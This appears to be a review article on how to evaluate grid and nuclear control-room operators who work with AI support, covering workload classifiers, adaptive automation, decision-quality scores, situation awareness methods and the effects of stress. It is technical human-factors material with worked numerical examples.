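The classifiers did only modestly better than guessing for pilots who were not in the training data. In the arithmetic study, overlapping windows improved the score for people in the training data and slightly lowered it for people who were not. Much of the improvement may have come from near-copies, because the extra windows came from the same arithmetic problems.

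Training on data from the same pilot is not enough either. When Xu and colleagues held back one whole flight segment for testing and trained on the same pilot's other segments, the best scores fell to 0.529 for stress and 0.388 for workload. Four segments per pilot are too few for a reliable result, but the drop suggests that the score of 0.853 depended heavily on training with other windows from the same segment.

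The classifier can also use shortcuts unrelated to a person's identity. Skin temperature changed steadily over the flight, so it partly indicated how much time had passed. Without skin temperature, the classifier's stress score for new pilots fell from 0.607 to 0.488. A classifier in a control room might similarly learn the hour of the shift.

Other recent studies also report weak results for new people. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), average accuracy was 0.71, 0.632 and 0.499 on three wearable-sensor datasets, well below the results in ordinary tests. Averages also hide large differences between people. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) reports balanced accuracies from 0.451 to 0.982 across 21 new people, and its effort estimates for one of them were worse than guessing. A company buying such a system can't tell in advance which operators' load it will estimate badly.

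*A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (2026) warns that random train-test splits inflate accuracy. *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026) calls its own results optimistic for people already seen in training, and recommends leave-one-subject-out testing and comparison with a classifier that always gives the most common answer.

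A control room has a fixed staff, so it could train a separate classifier for each operator. Vogl and colleagues found that personal classifiers were 13% more accurate on average than one trained on all participants. But the study had only three participants, some from the research team, and windows from the same five-minute trial could appear in both the training and test sets. In a better test, the classifier would be trained on an operator's earlier shifts and tested on later ones. Xu and colleagues consider debriefing after a flight the most plausible use of their method for now.

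### A field study in a working control room

Afzal and colleagues used wearable sensors to study three operators from the Australian Energy Market Operator's Brisbane control room, where each operator works with seven screens. The operators had less than one year, 15 years and nearly 30 years of experience. For two days, the two less experienced operators dealt with simulated emergencies in a replica of the control room. For another two days, the newest and the most experienced operators wore the sensors during real handovers and quiet afternoons. Nine sessions with two operators each make 18 recordings, but the paper gives a total of 16.

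The researchers chose heart measurements over EEG because scalp electrodes would have been more intrusive and more sensitive to movement. They also attached the heart electrodes to the wrists instead of the chest to disturb the operators less, but the electrodes rubbed against the desk and added noise. One operator's heart data from a simulated cyberattack were unusable. The eye-tracking glasses, which only one operator at a time could wear, disconnected during another session, and nobody could interrupt a live shift or an official training session to restart them.

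Operators generally rated their load higher after unexpected events. In a bushfire scenario, the newest operator's rating rose from 10 to 53 on the 100-point scale after the first reports of fire, and the rating of the colleague with 15 years' experience rose from 31 to 80. As the fire cut more lines, the more experienced operator gave the maximum rating of 100 and said it was impossible to do everything the situation required. Both operators' heart rate variability fell during that second session, as expected under high load.

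At other times, ratings and heart data disagreed. Earlier in the bushfire, the newest operator's rating dropped back to 10 during a phase of mostly watching, yet heart rate variability fell from 0.69 to 0.65, a sign of greater strain. The colleague's variability rose from 0.79 to 0.83 even though the rated load had more than doubled. The researchers suggest that experience, the operators' different roles and the tense atmosphere may explain the disagreement. The heart data may have reflected stress while the ratings reflected work, but three operators are too few to tell whether this is the cause or the differences are just noise.

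The heart values need caution because the text gives no unit for them. They range from 0.59 to 0.89. In seconds, that would be far too large for RMSSD, which is usually a few hundredths of a second, but it would fit the average interval between beats, since 0.8 seconds corresponds to 75 beats a minute. If the values are average intervals, the study tracked heart rate rather than heart rate variability.

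Eye tracking produced the most practical findings. Operators arranged their screens for routine work, and in emergencies they had to look back and forth between distant screens. They also had to search hundreds of text documents for the right procedure. The researchers recommended placing related applications together and linking alarms and procedures to the relevant displays. These recommendations don't depend on gaze being a valid measure of load.

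### Estimates from logs and speech

Operators may find eye trackers and EEG caps too intrusive for daily use. Amazu et al. (2025) therefore examine the logs that plant control systems already keep of the process and the operators' actions. These logs can include alarms, acknowledgements, display changes and control inputs. Speech is another source of data where control rooms record calls and conversations.

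*Multimodal behavior and interaction as indicators of cognitive load* (Chen et al., 2013) treats behavioural data as a separate type of measure. *Behavioral Indicators* (Braarud and Pignoni, 2023) explains that behavioural measures capture voluntary actions, whereas physiological measures capture involuntary responses. Both what a person does and how they do it may be informative. For example, two operators might open the same five displays, one in a steady sequence and the other by jumping frantically between them.

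*An Investigation of Speech Features, Plant System Alarms, and Operator–System Interaction* (Braarud, Bodal and colleagues, 2020) tested whether speech, alarms and operators' interactions with the system could be used to estimate workload in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. Six crews of three operators worked through 12 scenarios and rated their workload every two minutes. A classifier using all three sources matched the rating category 67% of the time, compared with 63% for speech alone and 61% for alarms and interactions without speech. The most useful speech features were pitch, loudness and speed of articulation. Classifiers trained for single operators averaged 72% but ranged from 39% to 98%.

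An accuracy of 67% says little about overload. Braarud (2019), in *Dynamic estimation of operator cognitive workload from operators’ speech and human-system-interface logs*, a set of slides with preliminary results, breaks down the same overall figure:

| Classifier's estimate | Operator rated low | Operator rated medium | Operator rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 160 | 69 | 8 |
| Medium | 80 | 212 | 25 |
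| High | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier identified only one of 34 high ratings. Always predicting "medium" would have been right 51% of the time. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 48%, compared with 33% for guessing. The training and test data were split at random, so it was tested on operators whose data had also been used to train it.

Logs and speech are far less intrusive than sensors and have no electrodes to come loose, but an operator who is thinking hard without speaking or touching anything leaves almost no trace in them. The number of alarms measures task load, so a classifier that relies on it may give a veteran and a novice the same score for the same 38 alarms. Speech can reflect stress as well as load. *Application of Speech on Stress Recognition with Neural Network* uses recordings from 34 people in a simulated nuclear plant task to detect stress rather than load.

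A classifier trained before a company introduces AI support may misjudge load afterwards. Before the AI, many display changes and commands usually meant high load. With the AI, an operator may accept a recommendation with one click, after either careful checking or none, and the log shows equally little activity in both cases. The company would therefore need to collect new ratings and retrain the classifier after introducing the AI.

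Braarud and Pignoni propose looking for changes in how crews work. They reviewed 21 technical reports on simulator studies with professional nuclear operators. Under high load, some crews acknowledged alarms less reliably, lost track of the overall state of the plant, or dropped the last step of three-way communication, in which the sender confirms that the receiver has repeated a message correctly. In some accident scenarios, crews stayed on one step of a procedure for 10 to 15 minutes. Unlike a total load score, these signs can show how a crew is coping. But Braarud and Pignoni found no study that had systematically tested such signs across levels of load, and many of them can only be recognised by an expert who knows the plant.

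### Letting the estimate change the automation

A live estimate could also trigger help for the operator, an approach that researchers call adaptive automation. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested it with 12 student air traffic controllers in a realistic simulator. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic while wearing nine EEG electrodes. From these recordings, the software learned weights for the theta and alpha activity that best separated easy from hard. During the test it calculated

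load index = 30-second average of (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b),

where each f is the strength of a brain rhythm at one electrode, each w is its weight and b is a constant. Before this step, the software subtracted the effect of blinks and discarded two-second stretches with implausible jumps in the signal.

When the index passed a student's personal threshold, the display showed only critical alarms, highlighted the aircraft that was calling, made collision warnings more conspicuous and hid aircraft irrelevant to the sector. This help came on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic (p = 0.04), and students worked faster with it than without it (p = 0.045). Their NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), although each score covered a whole 15-minute run, including the easy part.

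These results support the idea only weakly. The sample was small, and the significant p-values were close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. The experiment also compared EEG-triggered help only with no help. Without a third condition in which the help was always on, or came on when traffic reached a set level, it is unclear whether the EEG added anything to the benefit of the better display.

False triggers are another concern, especially if the help works by hiding information. In the calibration data, the classifier distinguished easy from hard traffic with 75% accuracy. If a similar system were right 75% of the time for both high and low load, and an operator were overloaded in 10 of every 100 half-minute periods, it would switch the help on correctly in 7 or 8 of the 100 periods and wrongly in 22 or 23. About three in four activations would be false.

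*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) later extended the approach to the out-of-the-loop problem in air traffic control, where the danger is that operators are too little involved, rather than overworked. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) argues that an adaptive system needs separate live estimates of cognitive, physical, visual, speech and auditory load to determine what to change. For example, if an operator is busy talking, the system could show a message on the screen instead of requiring a spoken reply.

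AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for critical networks, has designed a Human Assessment Module for power grids, railways and air traffic. The module's two algorithms both use the heart's electrical signal and are fitted to the individual operator. One estimates cognitive performance on a continuous scale, and the other classifies the operator's stress level. The system would use the results to adjust its own level of autonomy without asking the operator anything. The developers believe this could increase trust in the AI and make operators more willing to accept it.

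The project's description of the module gives no sample size, accuracy or validation data. Fitting the algorithms to each operator makes sense because people differ, but the flight study shows how easily a personal classifier can look better than it is. Cognitive performance can also diverge from cognitive load. Before the module changes how much an AI does on a live network, its developers would need to show that it works on the same operators' later shifts and that a phone call or a walk across the room doesn't trigger it.

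## How can the quality of a control decision be scored?

Even a perfect estimate of cognitive load would not show whether an operator chose well. The outcome is an obvious but unreliable measure of a decision's quality, because a sound decision can end badly and vice versa.

Suppose that at minute 5 of the storm, the operator has three options. Switching at the substation causes a minor disruption, which the company values at 2 cost units, and fails 3% of the time because a circuit breaker jams. Shifting production costs 10 units and fails 1% of the time. Waiting costs nothing, but the wind drops in time in only 30% of such storms. If the parallel line disconnects, the cost is 100 units.

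If one operator switches and another waits, each in a separate storm of this kind, the one who switched will have the better outcome about 68% of the time. In 29% of cases both storms end well, in 2% both end badly, and in 1% the operator who waited does better. Hundreds of storms would make the difference clear, but few control rooms see that many comparable ones. People who know how a decision turned out also tend to judge it by the result, which psychologists call outcome bias.

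### Four kinds of score

Outcome scores describe the state of the system after the decision. Two common ones are the time it takes to reach a safe state and the safety margin that remains:

time margin = deadline − time when the action takes effect

load margin = (limit − load after the action) / limit

An operator who orders the switching at minute 6 relieves the line at minute 12, which leaves a time margin of 8 minutes. If the line then carries 91% of its continuous limit, the load margin is 9%. Engineers set the equipment limits used as the reference, so neither the operator nor the AI can influence it. Spielman and Hill (2017), in *A Summary Comparison of Design Evaluation Techniques*, consider timing and accuracy strong measures, especially when software collects them automatically. But someone still has to define when the clock starts. In the storm, it could start at the first alarm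 or when the screens first showed enough to recognise the overload.

A second approach compares the operator's action x with a reference action x₀:

distance = |x − x₀| / x₀

A decision can be scored by how closely it matches a reference decision, which can come from a written procedure, an expert panel or an optimisation program. If the reference is to divert 120 megawatts and the operator diverts 90, the distance is 25%. Choices without a natural scale score 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This method assumes one right answer, but Spielman and Hill point out that a full-scale simulation may allow several successful paths, some of them equally efficient. Errors of the same size can also have different consequences. Diverting 30 megawatts too little might leave the line overloaded, while diverting 30 too much might only waste money.

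Experts can instead rate how the operator reached the decision, using a weighted checklist:

process score = Σ(weight × rating) / Σ(weight)

For the storm, a panel might give 5 points for noticing the overload, 4 for checking that the switching won't overload another line, 3 for telling the neighbouring control room, and 2 for checking afterwards whether the load has fallen. An operator who does everything except check the switching gets 10 of the 14 points, or 71%.

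The experts set this reference themselves, so their agreement needs testing. Airlines have the same problem when instructors rate crews in simulators, and Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues, in *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, argue that a training programme built on such data needs a process for demonstrating their reliability. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

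κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each find 40 of 50 decisions acceptable and agree on 42 of the 50. That is 84% agreement, but chance alone would give 68%, so kappa is only 0.5. To limit outcome bias, the experts should watch each recording only up to the moment of the decision and rate any later steps separately.

The last kind of score is the loss against the best available option, which decision theorists call regret:

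loss = expected cost of the chosen option − lowest expected cost of any option

Switching has an expected cost of 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 5 units, compared with 11 for shifting production and 70 for waiting. Subtracting the lowest expected cost from each gives losses of 0, 6 and 65. These losses are the same whether or not the breaker jams, and unlike a simple match score, they distinguish a slightly worse choice from a reckless one.

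The reference here depends on someone's estimates of the costs and probabilities, so it helps to vary those estimates. Waiting would become the best option only if the chance of a disconnection fell from 70% to below 5%, so the conclusion that waiting isn't the best option is fairly safe. But if the breaker jammed 10% of the time instead of 3%, shifting production would be better than switching. A company with poor data on its breakers therefore shouldn't penalise an operator for choosing either of those two.

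The scores can rank the same operators differently. In the table, one operator checks the switching and orders it at minute 7, but the breaker jams. Another accepts the AI's recommendation unchecked at minute 6, and it works. A third notices the overload but only watches it until the wind drops.

| Score | Who sets the reference | Checked, breaker jammed | Unchecked, worked | Waited, wind dropped |
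|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Engineers | Line lost | Line saved | Line saved |
| Match with reference action | Procedure writers, experts or an optimiser | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Process score | Expert panel | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| Loss | Whoever estimates costs and probabilities | 0 | 0 | 65 |

The outcome score does not detect the missing check, but it is the only one of the two that would show that this company's breakers jam more often than anyone thought.

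### Scoring nuclear crews with OPAS

The Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS) turns the weighted checklist into a standard procedure. It comes from the OECD Halden Reactor Project, a long-running nuclear research programme in Norway. LeBlanc, Powers and colleagues used it at Idaho National Laboratory to prepare for a test of new overview displays, as described in *A Pilot Study Investigating the Effects of Advanced Nuclear Power Plant Control* (2015).

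Before the trial, process experts choose the main goal of each scenario, divide it into subgoals, and list the actions each subgoal requires. They weight the actions and subgoals by importance on a five-point scale. In a scenario with failed pumps, the list included entering the correct procedure, identifying that both pumps had stopped, asking someone to inspect them, and confirming that reactor power had dropped to about 90%.

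During the run, an observer who knows the scenario marks each item as completed or missed, and the software records the time. If the crew does something unexpected, the observer makes a note and reviews the video later with a process expert.

One simple way to combine the weights is to score each subgoal by the weighted share of its actions that the crew completes, then take the weighted average of the subgoal scores. Suppose a subgoal with weight 5 has actions weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the crew misses only the last one. Its score is (5 + 3) / 10, or 0.8. Another subgoal, with weight 3, has two equally weighted actions, and the crew completes one, for a score of 0.5. The overall score is (5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.5) / 8, or about 69%.

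The Idaho pilot tested only whether the method was practical. Its one crew consisted of two former Navy nuclear operators, with their trainer in the third seat. The observer scored them live but sometimes had to ask a colleague whether an action had happened. At one point the crew took a path where the observer was not sure what the correct action was. LeBlanc and colleagues left formal tests of the score's validity and sensitivity for later.

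Fixing the list in advance prevents a lucky outcome from affecting the score, but it also favours the route the experts expected. If the AI proposes a sound switching operation that nobody had considered, a crew that uses it could lose points for skipping steps it no longer needs. The experts therefore have to write lists that allow for both routes, and use them to score crews with and without the AI.

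IFE, the Halden project's host institute, has since developed another tool, SCORE, which instructors and observers use to give ratings during and after a scenario. According to IFE (2022), projects that used it include the validation of a control room at Sweden's Oskarshamn 2 reactor in 2015 and of a Duke Energy turbine control system in 2018. Operators can also use it to rate themselves, and the instructor can raise any gap between their ratings and the observer's in the debriefing.

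### When the AI supplies the right answer

If the AI's recommendation is used as the reference action, the score measures agreement with the AI and can rank a better operator below a worse one. The recommendation is convenient to use because it is available for every case and takes no extra work to obtain. Suppose the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases. An operator who accepts every recommendation scores 100 against the AI and 95 against the correct actions. A colleague who accepts all the correct recommendations and corrects three of the five errors scores 97 against the AI and 98 against the correct actions.

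The same circularity can arise in less obvious ways. An optimisation program may use the same faulty forecast as the AI, a loss calculation may take its probabilities from the AI's output, and experts who have seen the AI's recommendation may anchor on it, as operators do.

In power grid control, a researcher could score an operator's decision against several references. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports that grid operators resolve contingencies, such as the loss of a piece of equipment, using predetermined procedures and their own experience. The tool in that study adds recommendations from a neural network. The procedure, an experienced colleague and the network could each recommend a different action for the same case, so the operator's score would depend on which one the researcher picked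 as the reference.

A safer method is to have experts agree on the acceptable actions before the trial, without seeing the AI's output, and to run each action through a separate simulator. Some scenarios should contain AI errors that the researchers know about. In the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, a regulatory officer checks final decisions against established standards, which at least keeps the reference independent of the operator and AI being scored. A tool like GridOptions doesn't give a single recommendation to match, so a loss score fits better. Agreement with the AI is still worth recording as evidence of reliance, but it does not measure decision quality.

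### Did the operator spot the fault?

Before choosing an action, an operator often has to decide from a reading or an alarm whether something is wrong. Signal detection theory separates two influences on this decision: how well the operator can tell faults from normal cases, and how readily the operator reports a fault.

The theory assumes that each case produces some strength of evidence in the operator's mind. Evidence varies along a bell curve for normal cases and along a second, higher bell curve for faults, and the operator reports a fault whenever the evidence passes a threshold. In the simplest version the two curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′:

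d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, or the share of faults the operator reports, and F is the false alarm rate, or the share of normal cases the operator wrongly reports as faults. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The threshold has its own measure:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A value of zero means the operator leans neither way, and a negative value means the operator is ready to call a fault on weaker evidence.

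Suppose operators review 60 cases without AI support and 60 comparable cases with it. Each set contains 20 faults.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 18 of 20 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| False alarms | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| d′ | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | 1.64 + 0.25 = 1.90 |
| c | −0.22 | −0.70 |

With the AI, the operators caught more faults, but their discrimination fell and they were readier to call a fault. A company that counted only the faults caught would miss this and conclude that the AI had helped. The theory predicts that the operators, with their original d′ of 2.12, could have reached a 95% hit rate alone just by lowering their threshold, and would have raised about 13 false alarms instead of 16.

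In the test, operators caught one more fault and raised eight more false alarms. That change is worthwhile if a missed fault does more harm than eight false alarms. But faults made up a third of the test cases. If only one case in 1,000 were a fault on a normal shift, the same rates would produce about 4,000 extra false alarms for each extra fault caught.

The sample is also small. If the cases are independent, the difference of 0.22 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.68, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence for the lower threshold is stronger but still inconclusive, with a change of 0.48 and a standard error of 0.34. A perfect score is also a problem, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers usually add half a case to the hits and one to the number of faults, so 20 of 20 becomes 20.5 of 21. They adjust the false alarms in the same way, and should make both adjustments in every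 condition.

### Speed and confidence

An operator can nearly always decide faster by looking at less evidence. If the AI cuts the average decision time from 9 minutes to 5 while the share of acceptable decisions falls from 90% to 84%, neither change alone shows whether the operators improved. Dividing the time by the share of acceptable decisions gives a ratio that improves from 10.0 minutes without the AI to 6.0 with it, but this ratio rewards every minute saved, even where an earlier decision brings no benefit.

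Testing operators with several deadlines is more informative than using one, because the AI's effect can depend on how much time they have. Suppose that without the AI, 60% of decisions are acceptable when operators must commit by minute 4, 80% by minute 8 and 90% by minute 12. With the AI, the figures are 75%, 84% and 88%. The AI then helps most at minute 4, while the operator can still shift production, and may do slight harm by minute 12, when there has been more time to think.

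Confidence matters because it affects what operators do next. Someone who is 95% sure will probably not call a colleague or look for more data. To measure calibration, researchers ask for a probability that the decision is right, before anyone reveals the answer, and compare it with the share of decisions that were right. The Brier score averages the squared errors:

B = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if experts judge the decision acceptable and 0 if they don't. Lower scores are better. If an operator gives 90% confidence to ten decisions and seven are acceptable, B is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. Stating 50% every time would give the same score, and stating 70% would give 0.21.

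An operator who reports 70% confidence in every decision and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use those ratings to tell which decisions need a second look. Researchers should also check whether confidence is higher for good decisions than for bad ones. This is especially useful with AI support, because a fluent recommendation might raise an operator's confidence equally for good and bad decisions.

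### Testing what the operator knew

An operator who has misunderstood the situation can still make the right decision, particularly if the AI supplied it, so researchers also test situation awareness during the scenario. The three best-known methods are the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) and the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART).

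In SAGAT, researchers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask the operator questions with verifiable answers. At minute 6 of the storm, they might ask how much current the parallel line is carrying (perception), why it is overloaded (comprehension), and what will happen to the neighbouring lines if it disconnects (projection). An operator who has accepted the AI's advice without opening the grid diagram may remember the first answer from the alarm text but fail the other two questions.

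LeBlanc and colleagues used a shorter variant in their Idaho pilot. They stopped each scenario three times and asked each crew member about four randomly chosen plant readings, such as whether a level was increasing, decreasing or stable, along with a few broader questions. The simulator log supplied the correct answers for the readings. With three choices per question, a person who guesses will get a third of them right, so researchers can correct the share correct p for the guessing rate g:

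corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

If an operator answers 8 of 12 such questions correctly, the raw score is 67% and the corrected score is 50%.

The crew found the first freeze disorienting but soon adjusted. The larger practical limit is that nobody can freeze a live system. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to look for alternatives. Good questions also take a lot of preparation. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends interviewing experts to work out what a person in each role must perceive, understand and predict. Because the screens are blank, SAGAT also gives no credit to an operator who doesn't remember a value but knows exactly where to find it.

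In SPAM, the screens stay on and operators answer one question at a time while they work. An assistant might telephone to ask whether the load on the parallel line is rising. The score combines accuracy with response time, on the assumption that an aware operator either knows the answer or can find it quickly. Operators may postpone a question until they have time, which makes the method easier to tolerate, but researchers then learn least about the busiest moments. A slow answer can also reflect high load rather than poor awareness.

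SART asks operators to rate themselves after the run. Its originators developed it for pilots, and Stojmenova Pečečnik and Jakus, in *Translation of Situation Awareness Rating Technique Questionnaire in Slovenian*, note that its use has spread to driving research. The common version has ten questions on seven-point scales, such as how changeable or complicated the situation was. Three concern the demand on attention (D), four the supply of attention (S), and three the operator's understanding (U). *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* gives the standard formula:

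SA = U − (D − S)

The ten-question SART score can range from −14 to 46. Suppose an operator without the AI reports 15 for understanding, 17 for demand and 20 for supply, which gives a score of 18. With the AI, demand drops to 11 and understanding to 13, while supply stays at 20. The awareness score rises to 22 because the situation felt easier, even though the operator reports understanding less. Evaluations of AI support that use SART should therefore report the three parts separately.

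Self-ratings have a more basic problem, because people cannot report what they failed to notice. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes evidence that SART scores vary with workload and confidence. In one experiment, higher SART scores went with greater confidence in answers to factual questions but lower accuracy. People can also rate themselves higher after succeeding, so luck can affect these scores too. Green and colleagues cite research in which SART predicted mission performance, but only weakly.

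The same review favours SAGAT as current best practice, relying heavily on a meta-analysis by Endsley, who developed the method. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, compared with 64% for SPAM. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in 6 of the 15 studies that measured these effects, whereas SAGAT did so in none of 11. Salmon, who has no stake in SAGAT, also found support for freeze questions in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* and doubted ratings made after the trial. But the three methods compared there did not correlate significantly, so a company cannot swap one for another between its baseline test and its test with the AI. Evidence on SAGAT's reliability is also thin. In a study of nursing students, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, mostly below the NRC guide's minimum of 0.70.

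### Does situation awareness explain performance?

Critics suspect that the term "situation awareness" often renames a failure without explaining it. For example, investigators may say that an operator who missed an overload had lost situation awareness, when their only evidence for the loss is the missed overload. Sarter and Woods, two researchers on human work with automation, called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". On this view, a designer learns more by asking whether the operator failed to look at a display, misread it, or forgot what it showed during a telephone call.

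Defenders reply that situation awareness can be measured before the outcome and separately from it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Green and colleagues say that good awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee it. They also cite an experiment in which operators understood the situation less well under full automation than under partial automation or none. Counting errors would not have shown that the problem was comprehension.

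The correlation does not settle the dispute. Experienced operators probably answer more questions correctly and also make better decisions, so experience could produce the correlation even if awareness had no effect of its own. Some questions may also be so similar to the task that they measure the same performance again. For example, if the task is to notice an overload and the question is whether a line is overloaded, a correlation is almost certain.

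Researchers also disagree about whose awareness counts. Some locate it in the whole system of people, displays and software. A grid operator may not know the flow on a particular line because a colleague is watching it or the AI will raise an alarm. A questionnaire given only to that operator would record a gap, although the control room has the information. This objection to individual questionnaires is weaker if the colleague is on the telephone or the AI is wrong, because the operator then needs to know the flow personally.

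The case that situation awareness explains decision quality is strongest if operators answer the awareness questions before they act. Researchers could freeze the storm simulation at minute 6, before the operator commits, and test whether the answers predict the loss score better than experience and cognitive load do. *Crew Situation Awareness, Diagnoses, and Performance in Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Process*, a study from the Halden project, collected the kind of data this test requires. It recorded awareness, diagnoses, objective performance and rated performance separately for eight crews across five scenarios. Separate measures make it possible to find crews that understood the fault but acted badly, or acted well on a wrong diagnosis. With AI support, the second group deserves particular attention because their good decisions may depend entirely on the AI being right.

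## How does stress change decisions, and how can a test reproduce it?

An operator who scores well in a calm simulator may do worse in a real storm, when a mistake could cut off thousands of customers. To measure how much worse, and whether AI support helps, researchers have to put operators under stress without changing the decision they want to study.

### Effects on attention, memory and the search for options

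*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined the results of 51 experiments on a total of 2,486 people. Each experiment exposed people to a stressor, such as giving a speech in front of judges, and compared their results on short mental tests with results from an unstressed condition. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means stress made results worse.

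| Ability | Use in the storm | Effect of stress |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Keeping line loads in mind while reading alarms | −0.20 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Dropping a first diagnosis when new readings contradict it | −0.30 |
| Selective attention | Ignoring alarms that don't matter | −0.21 |
| Response inhibition | Holding back a habitual action | +0.30 |

These effects are small. At −0.20, about 58% of unstressed people would score higher than the average stressed person. But the effect on working memory was −0.30 in tests that came close to filling it and −0.05 in the others, so a trial that uses only simple scenarios could miss the effect. The result for flexibility comes from six experiments, and a later experiment, *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, found a brief improvement.

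Researchers also dispute the contrast between attention and inhibition. In a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Dang (2017) argued that Shields and colleagues had miscategorized several tests. Dang thought that one of them, in which people repeat a sequence, measured working memory. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research. The benefit for inhibition is uncertain in any case, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.57.

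Starcke and Brand published a meta-analysis of decisions under uncertainty in the same year. According to the summary in *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, stress had a significant effect only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. One proposed explanation is that stress draws people towards large, immediate rewards and away from thinking about losses. Another is that stressed people decide unsystematically, without considering all the options. Either tendency could harm the storm operator, for whom waiting has no immediate penalty but may lead to one of 100 units later.

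People's choices in gambling tasks depend on their appetite for risk as well as their ability. *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski) avoided this problem by using puzzles with a right answer. In each puzzle, the 42 participants, mostly students, saw eight items with weights and values, and had up to 40 seconds to decide whether some combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Each participant attempted 72 puzzles after a stressful task and 72 after a harmless version of it, on different days.

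The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol, a stress hormone, clearly rose. A cortisol response one standard deviation higher went with 1.7 percentage points lower accuracy. The drop was 4.5 points on puzzles where people used up all their time and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points on the rest. It was largest when a valid combination existed. People with higher cortisol who ran out of time were less likely to answer "yes", perhaps because they hadn't found the combination. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs testing on new data, but it suggests that operators are most vulnerable when a deadline cuts off their search for options.

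Stress seems to impair well-practised routines less. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which paramedics treated a simulated cardiac patient. Under high stress they still carried out the rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and later recall of the case got worse. A process score based mainly on routine steps could therefore show no drop even when a crew was coping badly.

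### What Yerkes and Dodson found

Many writers on operator performance say that operators perform best at moderate arousal and worse at lower or higher levels, so that performance follows an inverted U. They usually cite the Yerkes-Dodson law, as Grzeszczuk and colleagues do in discussing air traffic controllers.

In the original experiment, reported in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) trained 40 mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where they received an electric shock. They counted how many attempts each mouse needed before it went three days (30 attempts) without an error. They varied the strength of the shock and made the choice easier or harder by changing how much the boxes differed in brightness.

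The shock that produced the fastest learning was weaker for harder choices. With the easy choice, the strongest shock (420 units) worked best, and there was no inverted U. With the medium choice, 300 units worked better than a weaker or a stronger shock. With the hard choice, 195 units worked best, but only two mice received each strength.

Yerkes and Dodson's mouse experiment is weak evidence about control-room operators. The mice were learning a new habit, while operators use skills they already have. The shocks punished errors, so they also taught the mice what to avoid, whereas the stress of a storm doesn't show an operator which decisions are wrong. Yerkes and Dodson also measured the current, not the animals' arousal. *Yerkes-Dodson* (Teigen, 1994) traces how later writers changed the meaning of the law. *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U* (Hancock and Ganey, 2003) describes the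 law as only tangentially related to human performance under stress and calls for replacing it with a model based on attention and adaptation.

*Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* defends the law, listing replications in cats, rats and people. But even if the curve exists, it is little help in predicting how a particular operator will respond to stress until someone locates the peak. Any result fits the curve in a trial with only a calm and a stressed condition. If operators improve, they were below the peak; if they get worse, they went past it; and if nothing changes, the two conditions lie on opposite sides. Testing the curve requires at least three levels of stress and a prediction made in advance. Shields and colleagues found that more severe stressors impaired working memory more, but they fitted a straight line, which could not have revealed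 a peak.

### The US Navy's programme

In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane. A congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress may have contributed, and the US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to study how stress affects decisions and how to reduce its harmful effects.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes errors that experienced officers made in early simulator tests. Some confused radar contacts with similar numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. These errors resemble the losses in working memory and flexibility that Shields and colleagues later found in laboratory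 tests.

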